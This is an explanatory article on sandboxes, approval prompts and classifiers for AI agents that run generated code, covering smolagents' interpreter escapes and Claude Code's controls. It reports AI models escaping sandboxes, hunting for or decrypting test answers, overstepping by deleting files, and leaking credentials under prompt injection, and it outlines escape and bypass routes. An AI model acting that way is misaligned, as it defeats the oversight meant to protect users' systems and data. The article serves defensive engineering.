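# Sandboxing and permissions for AI agents that run generated code

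## Why generated code is harder to supervise than single tool calls

An AI agent is software that connects a language model to a computer, so that the model's output can read a file, query a database or send a message. Many agents now act by writing and running short programs. The usual controls are permissions, which determine whether an action may go ahead, and sandboxes, which limit the files, network addresses, processes and secrets that the code inside them can reach. The machine and software outside a sandbox is called the host. Engineers built sandboxes for untrusted code long before language models existed, but an agent's untrusted code comes from a tool that the user chose to run, and it may be only seconds old.

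### Tool calls and code actions

Agents have commonly acted through tool calls, each of which is a request to run one named function with stated arguments. The request is usually written in JSON, a text format for structured data. The developer gives the model a schema for each function, as OpenAI explains in its guide to function calling. The model fills in the arguments, the developer's application runs the function, and the model reads the result before making its next request. At every step, the application has the function name and all the arguments before it runs the function, so it can stop the call.

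Safety advice for agents relies heavily on that stopping point. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call, and that applications should show the user a call's inputs before sending them so that the user can catch accidental or deliberate data leaks. The protocol doesn't require a particular interface, but applications usually implement these recommendations with an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse an action before it runs.

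A code action is a program that the model writes and the agent software runs as one step. Researchers had already used generated code to control robots and game characters when *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed CodeAct, a general framework for code actions.

Wang and colleagues tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several calls to several tools. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74% of the tasks when it acted in Python, compared with 52% in JSON and 54% in plain text, and it needed about two fewer turns on average. On tasks that took only one call, the three formats had much more similar results. Most of the gain therefore came from composition, because a program can store a result in a variable, repeat a step for every item in a list, branch on a condition and import existing packages.

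Cost also pushes developers toward generated code. In one example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, moving from direct calls to code cut the text the model had to process from 150,000 tokens (word fragments) to 2,000. The saving depends on the task. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, a developer guide, reports about 38% fewer billed input tokens on a benchmark with 75 tools, but a cost increase of about 8% on tasks where each turn made only one or two calls in sequence. Code saves money on jobs with many steps, which are also the jobs with the most to review.

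### One job done both ways

Suppose a firm asks an agent to read a folder of 40 invoices, total them and email the result to its accounts department, whose address is in a settings file in the same folder. With tool calls, the agent lists the folder, reads the settings file, reads the invoices one at a time and sends the email, 43 calls in all. The last might look like this:

```json
{"name": "send_email",
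 "arguments": {"to": "accounts@example.com",
               "subject": "Invoice total",
               "body": "Total: 18,240.50"}}
```

A reviewer who sees this call knows the recipient and the full message. The 40 file reads are just as clear because each one names its file. If the seventeenth named a payroll record, the reviewer could refuse that read without blocking the others.

Even so, much stays hidden from the reviewer. The email call doesn't show whether the total is right, and a person approving the third call doesn't know what the forty-third will be. Arguments are also less informative when the function is broad. If a tool takes a whole shell command as its argument, the reviewer is again looking at a small program. People also stop reading prompts when there are as many as 43 of them. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of its coding agent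 Claude Code approved roughly 93% of the prompts they saw.

As a code action, the same job fits in one step:

```python
import json
from pathlib import Path
from invoice_reader import read_invoice

folder = Path("invoices")
settings = json.loads((folder / "settings.json").read_text())

total = 0
for path in folder.glob("*.pdf"):
    total += read_invoice(path).amount

send_email(to=settings["accounts_address"],
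           subject="Invoice total",
           body=f"Total: {total:,.2f}")
```

This code is easier to review than separate tool calls in one respect, because the reviewer can read the whole plan before anything runs. A competent reader can see that the visible code sends one email containing one number.

However, the code no longer shows the specifics. The loop does not show how many files it will open, or which ones, and an entry in the folder could be a link to a file elsewhere on the disk. The recipient is now a variable read from the settings file, so anyone who can edit that file can change where the email goes. The third line imports `invoice_reader`, an invented package standing in for any third-party library. That import may bring in thousands of lines of code that run with the same access as the program, and some of them might upload scanned pages to a text-recognition service.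 The total is unknown until the loop finishes. A reviewer who approves the program approves every run the code could produce, whatever files are in the folder at the time.

Better checking software can only partly solve this problem, because Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial question about what a program computes for every possible program. Many programs are easy to check, and a strict checker can reject the rest, but rejecting more programs takes away more of the flexibility that made code attractive.

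The model also sees less. In Anthropic's implementation, the results of calls made inside a program go back to the running code, and only the program's final output enters the model's context (the text it works from). With direct calls, the model reads all 40 invoices and may notice that one is in a different currency. With the program above, it reads none of them and can't tell from the total whether it is correct.

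OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Programmatic Tool Calling*, recommends direct calls wherever each result needs fresh judgement, and also by default for writes and approval-sensitive actions, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". In the invoice example, a program would add up the invoices, and the model would then send the email in a separate, visible call. Some systems, such as the one described in Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, can also pause a program when it reaches a function that the host provides and show a person the arguments, but this covers only operations that go through the host.

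### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents by origin: the user, the model, or an attacker from outside.

Users can do harm through malice or carelessness. They may tell an agent to bypass a check that annoys them, or to run a destructive command they do not understand. In the invoice job, someone might point the agent at the whole finance drive because that is quicker than finding the right folder.

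Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were running on to decrypt its answer key. The company expects this risk to change as models become more capable, but does not assume it will shrink. Stronger models make fewer obvious errors, but they are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

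Smaller oversteps matter too. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks that measured how often agents took unrequested actions. When the experimenters removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, Claude Code's rate rose from 0% to 17.1%. An agent that cannot open one of the invoices might similarly write a program that installs a converter from the internet, and each line of that program would look like a reasonable way to get the job done.

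Outside attackers can target the agent's software by conventional means, or they can use prompt injection, which is text that gets an agent to follow an attacker's instructions. The text is often hidden in something the agent reads, such as the small print of an invoice. Rashidi explains that prompt injection works because a language model processes the user's request and the contents of a file as the same kind of token, and nothing in its architecture marks one as a command and the other as data.

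Generated code can reduce or increase the influence of instructions hidden in data. If a program extracts the amounts from a set of invoices and returns only their sum, an instruction in the small print never enters the model's context and cannot influence it. But if the model first reads one invoice to learn the layout, an instruction hidden in that invoice can shape the entire program the model then writes. An attack can also bypass the model entirely. Anthropic warns developers that tool results may contain code snippets, and that a program may run them if it interprets outside data as code.

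Injected instructions can also arrive through the user. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine setup work, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. One step was to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The company's detection methods look for actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. A reviewer inspecting the agent's work would have faced the same difficulty.

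### What needs protecting

Whatever its origin, the harm has to pass through a few of the computer's resources: files, the network, secrets such as passwords and access keys, and the host operating system's kernel.

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends giving an agent access only to the directories it needs, and making that access read-only where possible. The invoice program could do its work with read access to one folder. Read-only access still has risks, because project folders often contain configuration files with passwords.

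Egress control limits where code in the sandbox can send data over the network. An egress rule can be an allowlist, which permits only the destinations it names, or a denylist, which blocks only the destinations it names. If the host sends the email on the invoice program's behalf, the program needs no network access of its own.

Secrets are safest where generated code cannot read them. Anthropic recommends a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that adds the access key to each outgoing request. The code can then use the service without holding the key, so it cannot leak the key. It can still misuse the service for as long as the proxy forwards its requests.

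The kernel is the core of the operating system. Programs cannot open files or network connections themselves, so they make system calls, which the kernel carries out or refuses. Because the kernel enforces the restrictions on files, network and secrets, code that exploits a flaw in the host's kernel may be able to bypass all of them at once.

These protections depend on one another. A program that can read confidential files cannot leak them if it has no way to send data out, and an open network connection exposes little if the sandbox holds nothing private. The invoice job is harder to secure because it needs some access to both private data and the network.

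### Supervising an agent and limiting it

Approval prompts are a way to supervise what an agent does, while sandboxes limit what it can do. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the security guide for its coding agent Codex, describes a separate setting for each. The sandbox mode determines what the agent's commands can technically access, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where permission modes determine whether a call runs and isolation restricts what a command can access while it runs.

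Limits are useful because they do not depend on anyone understanding the code. A reviewer has to work out what the invoice program will do, whereas a sandbox can restrict it to one folder and no network without anyone predicting its behavior. The same restrictions apply whether the risk comes from a careless user, an overeager model or a successful prompt injection. Rashidi argues that even a well-aligned model can carry out a dangerous action if nothing around it prevents that, and that an attacker who has taken over a model gains nothing if the execution layer blocks the action.

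Training models to resist manipulation makes harm less likely but does not limit how severe it can be. Anthropic reports that single attempts on a benchmark of prompt injection attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, rising to between 5% and 6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to earlier failures. This resistance is strong, but a persistent attacker will sometimes succeed, and the damage then depends on what the agent can access.

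Limits on what an agent can access don't account for purpose. An agent that may read invoices and send email can send the invoices to the wrong person without breaking any of them. Anthropic cautions that any setup with outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read, and that any setup with a writable project folder lets the agent alter the project. Supervision is therefore still useful even with a good sandbox, especially for the few actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI advises developers to require approval before high-impact actions, whether the request comes directly from the model or from a program.

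A sandbox can also fail, and the repair depends on how it fails. In a sandbox escape, code breaks through the sandbox's boundary and gains access to the host, for instance through a kernel flaw. In a bypass, the boundary holds, but a trusted component outside it does the forbidden thing on the code's behalf. For example, the invoice program might have no network access, but be able to call a `send_email` function that runs on the host and accepts any text and any recipient. The program could then leak customers' bank details by putting them in an email, even though the sandbox works as designed. The fix belongs in the email function, because rebuilding the sandbox would not prevent the leak.

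### Kinds of boundary

Developers use several kinds of boundary to confine generated code. They differ mainly in how much of the host the code still shares.

| Boundary | How it confines the code | What the code still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter | A purpose-built interpreter runs the program one operation at a time and refuses whatever its rules do not permit | The surrounding process and the kernel |
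| Operating-system process sandbox | The host's operating system restricts the files and network addresses that a process can reach | The kernel |
| Container | A group of processes gets its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel |
| gVisor | Software answers the program's system calls itself, so that few reach the host kernel | A small part of the kernel's functions |
| Virtual machine | The code runs under a separate kernel on virtual hardware; a microVM is a small, fast-starting version | The physical machine and the software that runs virtual machines on it |

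The order is only a rough guide to strength. Few people dispute that a restricted interpreter is weak as a sole defence. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, which documents one such interpreter, says that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure. Further down the table, the ranking depends on configuration. Anthropic rates isolation as good for its own process sandbox, dependent on setup for containers, and excellent for gVisor and virtual machines when correctly set up. It adds that a virtual machine is not automatically safer than gVisor, because its security depends heavily on the software that manages it and emulates its hardware devices. gVisor is harder to rank because it is neither a virtual machine nor a system call filter. Its developers call it an application kernel.

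Stronger isolation generally slows code down, and it can cut the agent off from files it needs to be useful. Anthropic therefore uses different kinds of isolation for different products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's disk. Claude Code works on the user's machine, inside a process sandbox backed by approval prompts, because Anthropic assumes that most of its users are developers who can read a shell command. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine because Anthropic does not expect its users to judge a command before approving it.

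## The restricted Python interpreter in smolagents

Hugging Face's smolagents is an open-source library for agents that act by writing Python. By default, the generated code runs on the developer's machine, in the same process as the agent. The only barrier between that code and the machine is LocalPythonExecutor, an interpreter that accepts a restricted form of Python and controls which operations a program may perform. It uses no operating-system isolation.

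### How the interpreter runs a program

LocalPythonExecutor first parses the program into an abstract syntax tree, a nested structure in which each node represents one piece of the program, such as an assignment, a loop or a function call. It then walks through the tree and executes each node with code that Hugging Face wrote for that kind of node. If it reaches a kind of node it has no code for, the program stops with an error.

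This short program adds up the areas of three circles:

```python
import math

total = 0
for radius in [1, 2, 3]:
    total += math.pi * radius ** 2
print(round(total, 2))
```

The program's tree has four branches: an import, an assignment, a loop and a call to `print`. At the import, the interpreter looks for `math` on its list of authorised modules. The default list has 11 entries, including `math`, `statistics` and `datetime`, so the import succeeds. The assignment stores 0 under the name `total` in the interpreter's table of variables. The interpreter then runs the loop body three times. Each time it reads `math.pi`, it checks that the attribute is not forbidden, then does the arithmetic.

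The last line calls `print` and `round`, which are among the built-in functions the interpreter makes available. The program cannot call functions that could run arbitrary code, such as `exec`. The printed result, 43.98, goes into a log that the model reads before its next step. The interpreter also keeps the variable `total`, so the model's next program can use it.

The interpreter counts elementary operations and stops a program that exceeds a cap. In the version Hugging Face describes in its tutorial, a `while` loop can run for at most a million iterations. The current version can also stop a program after a set number of seconds.

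The invoice program from the previous section would fail on its first line, `import json`, because `json` is not on the default list. The interpreter raises an error that names the refused module and lists the authorised ones. The model can read the error and try another approach, or the developer can authorise the module. The interpreter checks each node only when execution reaches it, so if a program sends an email on line 3 and attempts a forbidden import on line 10, the email is sent before the interpreter raises the error.

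### Why Python is hard to confine

LocalPythonExecutor replaces only the part of Python that runs the model's program. The lists, functions and modules that the program handles are still ordinary Python objects in the agent's process, with links to many other objects. An object refers to its class, which refers to the classes it inherits from. A function refers to the variables of the module that defined it, and a module refers to the modules it has imported.

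Python exposes these links because programmers need them for debugging and testing. Many have names that begin and end with two underscores, such as `__class__`, and programmers call them "dunder" attributes. A program that can follow the links freely may start from a harmless list and reach a function that deletes files or starts another program.

Authorised modules create the same problem. The `random` module is on the default allowlist, but it imports the `os` module for its own use, and `os` can run shell commands. The interpreter therefore has to stop programs from reaching `os` through `random`. In early 2025, Hugging Face did this by checking the names of submodules against a denylist of dangerous patterns.

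The node-by-node checks also cover only the model's own code. When that code calls a function from an authorised library, standard Python runs the function at full speed, without the restricted interpreter's rules.

Python's developers faced these difficulties long before language models. Python once included a module, `rexec`, for running untrusted code with restricted access. The developers disabled it in Python 2.3, released in 2003, because a redesign of Python's classes had created new ways to escape the restrictions, which nobody had time to fix. Python 3 removed the module.

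Victor Stinner, a core Python developer, tried again with a project called pysandbox but abandoned it in 2013 after three years, calling it broken by design. Each new escape had led to another restriction, until programs could not even delete a dictionary entry. Stinner concluded that Python should run inside an external sandbox, because protecting it from within meant trusting the entire interpreter, which is very large.

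### Escapes through incomplete checks

LocalPythonExecutor has had several escapes of its own. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, dates from July 2025 and describes a flaw that let attackers misuse authorised modules and functions to run any code on the host. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.)

Hugging Face had already added a safety layer that inspected the values returned during execution and blocked dangerous functions and modules. Miggo, a security company, traced the escape to a gap in this kind of inspection, which examined the final result of an expression but not every step that produced it. A built-in function could reach something forbidden partway through an expression that still ended in a harmless-looking list. The interpreter also gave programs some powerful built-in functions without checking what they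 returned. In version 1.17.0, Hugging Face wrapped these functions so the interpreter checks their results as soon as they return.

OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, lists this one twice. *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) rates it 7.6 out of 10, while *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), which republishes it under another number, rates it 9.9. The scores differ on whether a user has to take part in the attack and whether the damage extends beyond the component that contains the flaw. The judgement about damage depends partly on whether the interpreter counts as a security boundary.

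The next escape, CVE-2025-9959, used dunder (double-underscore) attributes. *JFSA-2025-001434277* (2025), an advisory from the software security company JFrog, reports that the interpreter checked these attributes incompletely, so a program could use them to escape the restricted environment. JFrog rated the flaw's severity 7.6. Its demonstration authorised no additional imports, so keeping the import list short would not have prevented the escape.

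Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 1.21.0, released in August 2025. According to Aikido's *smolagents is vulnerable to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2025), the new version blocks every dunder method not on an approved list. This is safer than blocking a list of dangerous names, because methods nobody thought of are blocked by default.

But the rule works only where the interpreter applies it. In March 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* reported that the repair was incomplete in three of the interpreter's functions. VulDB's *Submit #777623* traces one of these gaps to Hugging Face adding the new check to the function that normally reads attributes, but not to another function that reads them separately. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) rated the flaw 6.3 and listed no fix as of May, while Tenable's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) gives it a base score of 10.

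Snyk's *smolagents@1.26.0*, which covers a later release, lists a code injection flaw in the local interpreter that affects every version from 1.21.0 onwards, again with no fix.

These escapes all arose because an interpreter of this design has many functions that can access an attribute or return a value, and an attacker needs only one that lacks the right check. Each repair closed the route that someone had reported. The maintainers also have to keep the checks consistent as they add support for more of the language.

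To use such a flaw, an attacker must get the model to write hostile code. In its older tutorial, Hugging Face considered this unlikely because it thought targeted attacks on the interpreter would require a tampered-with model. The attack in JFrog's advisory requires only a prompt injection, which is much easier than tampering when the agent reads web pages or invoices from strangers. The interpreter shares a process with the agent, so code that escapes can access the same files as the agent and any keys the process holds, often including the model's API key.

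### Authorised libraries that do too much

A program can do harm without bypassing any check if the developer has authorised a library with more abilities than the job needs. Williams (2025), in *Autonomous AI Agents*, examined an example from Hugging Face's own course on agents, which had more than 100,000 sign-ups. The example authorised six additional modules, including `json` and the data-analysis libraries pandas and NumPy. These modules can give a program access to files, even though they look harmless compared with a module for running shell commands.

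Williams, writing for the security consultancy NCC Group, built an agent with the same list and asked it to read source files from the disk and create a new one using only those libraries. The attack did not work every time, but often enough to show the danger. Someone who controlled part of the agent's prompt could make the agent overwrite its own code, which would later run as ordinary Python outside the restricted interpreter.

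Williams's attack was a bypass in which the authorised library opened the file, so another check on attributes would not fix the problem. Williams recommends leaving the import list at its defaults and writing a specific tool for each thing the agent must do. For the invoice job, the developer could provide a function that takes the name of a file in one folder and returns the amount. The generated program would then need no library that can open files.

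The same thing happens with the network. If a developer authorises `requests`, a popular library for fetching web pages, the program can contact any address the host can reach, including internal services that a firewall hides from outsiders. Security databases classify this as a flaw in smolagents, and *CVE-2026-2654* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives it a severity score of 6.3. Miggo describes it as a design weakness, since no single line of code is at fault. One could also blame the developer for authorising a networking library. In either case, LocalPythonExecutor does not restrict outbound connections, so any restriction has to be enforced outside it.

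Even the cap on operations has this weakness, because it limits how many steps a program runs, not what those steps do. Hugging Face gives the example of a program that fills the disk by saving thousands of pictures with Pillow, an image library. A loop of 10,000 saves is far below the limit of a million passes.

### What Hugging Face promises now

Hugging Face's warnings about the interpreter have become much plainer, though it never described the interpreter as perfectly safe. The older tutorial called it a "first layer of security" that was "certainly not watertight", but said that no one had observed it damaging an environment. When version 1.21.0 blocked dunder calls, Hugging Face still told developers to use a remote executor for untrusted code. In *smolagents 1.25.0*, Roucher (2026) warns that programs can bypass the interpreter's restrictions and that it "must not be used as a security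 boundary".

Hugging Face's current reference, *Python code executors*, describes an interpreter that restricts access to imports and built-in functions and has features such as variables that persist between steps. It also states that the interpreter "is not a security sandbox".

Hugging Face warns that the local interpreter is not a security boundary, but smolagents still uses it by default. The quick-start example that Roucher gives for version 1.25.0 creates an agent with a web search tool and does not select an executor, so the agent's code runs in the local interpreter. A developer who copies the example gets an agent that reads untrusted text from the web and runs the code it generates in that interpreter.

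The remote executors run the generated code in a separate sandbox. Options include Docker containers and hosted services such as E2B, Modal and Blaxel. In the setup that Hugging Face's tutorial describes, the agent software stays on the developer's machine and calls the model from there. It sends each program to the sandbox and gets back only the output.

With a remote executor, standard Python runs the program inside a sandbox, so most of the restrictions on language features no longer apply. The import setting, which lists the additional modules a program may import in the local interpreter, instead lists the packages to install in the sandbox. Protection depends on how well the container or virtual machine is isolated and what the developer has put inside it.

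A developer can easily weaken that protection by passing secrets into the sandbox. In version 1.13.0, smolagents did not send the developer's keys to the sandbox. This was more secure, but code in the sandbox could not call other agents that needed a model. Hugging Face's workaround was to run the entire group of agents inside the sandbox and pass in an access token. This kept the host's files out of reach but put the token in the same environment as the generated code.

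The host also needs protection from the results that the sandbox returns. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) reported a flaw in how smolagents handled pickle, a Python format for storing objects. Unpacking a pickle can run code, so if a hostile program in the sandbox returns its result in this format and the host unpacks it, the host runs the attacker's code. This attack also bypasses the container or virtual machine without breaking it, because the flaw is in the trusted component that reads the results.

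Zero Day Initiative sent its report to a bug bounty programme, which rejected it as out of scope, and the maintainers closed the case as a duplicate. By default, the current remote executors accept only JSON, which carries data without running code, and raise an error if an object cannot be represented as JSON. Developers can still turn pickle back on, but Hugging Face advises doing so only if they fully trust the sandbox. Snyk still lists the pickle flaw as affecting every version.

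### The case for limits in the language

A restricted interpreter still has practical advantages. It comes with the library and needs no Docker installation or cloud account. It can block a single operation and return an error message explaining why, which the model can often use to correct its program. It also prevents many accidents, such as importing a module for deleting files or writing an endless loop. A simple check is usually enough to stop these because the model isn't trying to evade it. This protection is weaker against models that look for ways around obstacles, as Anthropic has seen Claude models do.

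Speed is another attraction of the restricted interpreter. Pydantic's *Monty*, a product page from a company that makes Python developer tools, lists about 900 milliseconds to start a local Docker container and complete a short agent run, and about 1,900 milliseconds for a hosted sandbox. The delay matters most when an application creates a new sandbox for every small program. An agent that keeps one sandbox open for an hour waits for it to start only once. Some hosted services have also reduced the delay. According to Hugging Face's reference, Blaxel can wake a hibernating virtual machine in under 25 milliseconds.

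Pydantic's answer to the delay is Monty, an interpreter for a subset of Python that its developers wrote from scratch in the programming language Rust. On the company's own figures, Monty starts and completes the same kind of run in 1.2 milliseconds. (Researchers also write interpreters for other purposes. CaMeL, for example, uses one to track where data came from.)

Unlike LocalPythonExecutor, Monty runs programs on its own virtual machine and contains no part of the standard Python interpreter (Docs.rs, *monty 0.0.21*). This virtual machine is a software engine that executes instructions, not a simulated computer. A program running in Monty can reach files, environment variables or the network only through functions and folders that the developer explicitly provides.

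Monty starts with almost nothing and lets the developer add abilities one at a time, whereas LocalPythonExecutor starts with a full Python runtime and tries to block the dangerous routes through it. Monty's design removes the main cause of the smolagents escapes. A program in Monty can follow every reference from every object it holds and still reach only what Monty implements, because the host's Python modules are not present.

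Monty cannot directly load libraries such as NumPy, which depend on the standard Python interpreter and compiled C code, because it supports neither. A model that has learned to solve problems with Python's many packages therefore has far fewer to work with. Monty's developers also label version 0.0.21 experimental and "not ready for prime time". A flaw in the interpreter could still expose the process around it. Willison (2026), in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, added a second boundary by running Monty inside WebAssembly, a format for executing compiled code in a restricted environment such as a web browser.

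The functions a developer supplies remain a risk however well the interpreter works. In the invoice job, an unrestricted `send_email` function would allow the same bypass in Monty as in any other sandbox.

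## Approval prompts and the sandbox in Claude Code

Claude Code runs on a developer's machine, where it can use the files, the shell and the network. Unlike the smolagents interpreter, it doesn't restrict the programming language. The model writes shell commands and scripts, and the machine's ordinary programs run them, so any control has to come from outside the code. Anthropic began by asking the user to approve each risky action, then added an operating-system sandbox, and in 2026 had a second model do most of the reviewing.

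### Asking the user

In the first design, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* mentions exceptions for a few safe commands, such as `echo`, which prints text. Anthropic thought this was workable for developers, who already installed packages from untrusted sources several times a week.

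Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt when they face many. Its main evidence was that users approved 93% of prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

Neither figure shows that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 97%. Someone who refuses 30 prompts at random has the same approval rate but catches only about one of the dangerous ones. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. That suggests they read the plans, but a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

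In a controlled experiment, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful overall. But low stakes alone would not explain the decline over a session, which is the pattern approval fatigue would produce.

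In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They watch the direction of the work and step in when it goes wrong. This supervision takes skill and attention, and Anthropic expects it to become harder as agents write more ambitious shell commands and work in groups. It also suits slow work better than code actions, since a short program can finish before anyone has read it.

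Many users also write standing rules so that Claude Code stops asking about certain commands. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had created such a rule for the shell in June 2026. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` approves any Python program the model writes, so it effectively removes prompts for code actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts.

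### Seatbelt and bubblewrap

In October 2025, Anthropic released a sandbox for the shell commands that Claude Code runs. On macOS it uses the built-in Seatbelt framework, and on Linux it uses bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process its own restricted view of the system. Claude Code starts each command inside the sandbox, and the operating system enforces the limits.

By default, a command can write only to the project's working directory, a temporary directory and any other directories the user has added. If it tries to change a file elsewhere, the operating system blocks the change and the command fails. By contrast, Anthropic's documentation from May 2026 describes default read access to the entire computer, except for certain denied directories.

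The sandbox blocks direct network access, so a command can reach the internet only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and checks each destination's hostname against an allowlist. When a command needs a new domain, the proxy holds the connection until someone decides whether to allow it.

The limits also apply to every process that a command starts. Otherwise, a program could avoid them by launching a second program. The smolagents interpreter checked the model's own code but not the library functions it called, whereas these limits cover both. Suppose the invoice program from the earlier example runs in Claude Code's sandbox, and its third-party `invoice_reader` package tries to upload scanned pages to a text-recognition service. The package runs under the same limits as the program, so the connection goes to the proxy and the user sees a prompt naming the service's domain.

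Anthropic argues that file limits and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a command could read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and send them to an attacker, while a command without file limits could change a file that a program outside the sandbox later trusts. Claude Code has an optional setting that turns off the file limits but keeps the network limits. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a command could then edit shell startup files or Claude Code's own settings. The next program to use those files would run with whatever access the altered file gave it, including network access.

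In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. This figure measures convenience, not how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. The reduction could still improve safety indirectly, because testers in Anthropic's experiment caught more dangerous commands when they had seen fewer prompts.

### What the sandbox leaves out

The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages run outside it and follow separate permission rules. Blocking sandboxed commands from reading a folder therefore does not stop Claude's file-reading tool from reading it, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit the web-fetching tool. Hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in its work) and local Model Context Protocol servers also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access.

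Some shell commands can also run outside the sandbox. Certain tools do not work inside it, so when a command fails there, Claude may ask to run it again without the sandbox. In manual mode, the user sees a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. But if the user has a standing rule that allows the command, that rule also approves the unsandboxed retry, and no prompt appears.

Anthropic acknowledges this weakness when it compares Claude Code with Claude Cowork. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it, and an injected instruction or a tired user's approval can cause that process to run a command unsandboxed. The command would then bypass Seatbelt or bubblewrap even though the sandbox was working correctly.

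The sandbox can also be absent without the user choosing this. Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 says it is off by default. On Windows it works only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux. If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to exit instead. Another setting prevents Claude Code from retrying commands outside the sandbox. To enclose the remaining tools and helper processes, Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the company's open-source sandbox software.

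### Auto mode

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with a review by a second model that Anthropic calls a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, and so do edits to files inside the project. The classifier reviews most of what remains, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

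The review has two stages. The classifier first gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it clears the action, the action runs. Otherwise, it considers the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. If it still blocks the action, Claude gets the reason and instructions to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

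The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else Claude wrote, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes the results of earlier actions, because hostile instructions usually arrive in files and web pages. As a result, the classifier may lack facts it needs. For example, if Claude tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether Claude found the job's identifier in a query or invented it.

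When Claude writes a script and then runs it, Anthropic intends the auto mode classifier to assess what the script does, even if the command that launches it looks harmless. Auto mode also suspends standing rules that allow whole interpreters, since those would let programs skip the review. The classifier does not tire, but it has the same difficulty as a human reviewer in predicting what a program will do from its text.

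### How often actions get through

In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of a set of overeager actions, in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not clearly authorise overwriting the project's history.

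A classifier that catches 83% of overeager actions still lets many through over time. If the misses are independent, the chance that it catches five out of five is 0.83 multiplied by itself five times:

1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 1 − 0.39 = 0.61

At least one of the five therefore gets through about 61% of the time. With ten such actions, the figure is about 84%.

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The chance of at least one miss in five such actions would then be between 38% and 83%. These figures also assume that misses are independent, which is doubtful. A vague request that misleads the classifier once may mislead it again later in the session. Misses would then cluster, so more sessions would have none, but some would have several.

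How much this matters depends on how often agents overstep, which *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured with permission checks switched off. In one scenario, a user makes a casual, harmless request to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Claude Code deleted all five files, which could have caused serious damage.

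The rise from 0% to 17.1% that Rashidi cites comes from Qu and colleagues, who ran Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 on 76 tasks, each in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the overstep rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. On the main benchmark of 500 tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7%, so 17.1% is not an upper limit. The same model overstepped in only 1.1% of tasks inside OpenHands, an agent that stops to ask before continuing, which suggests that the software around a model can matter more than the model. The automatic scoring was somewhat too strict, however. When people rechecked 50 runs, they judged about a quarter of those marked as oversteps to be acceptable.

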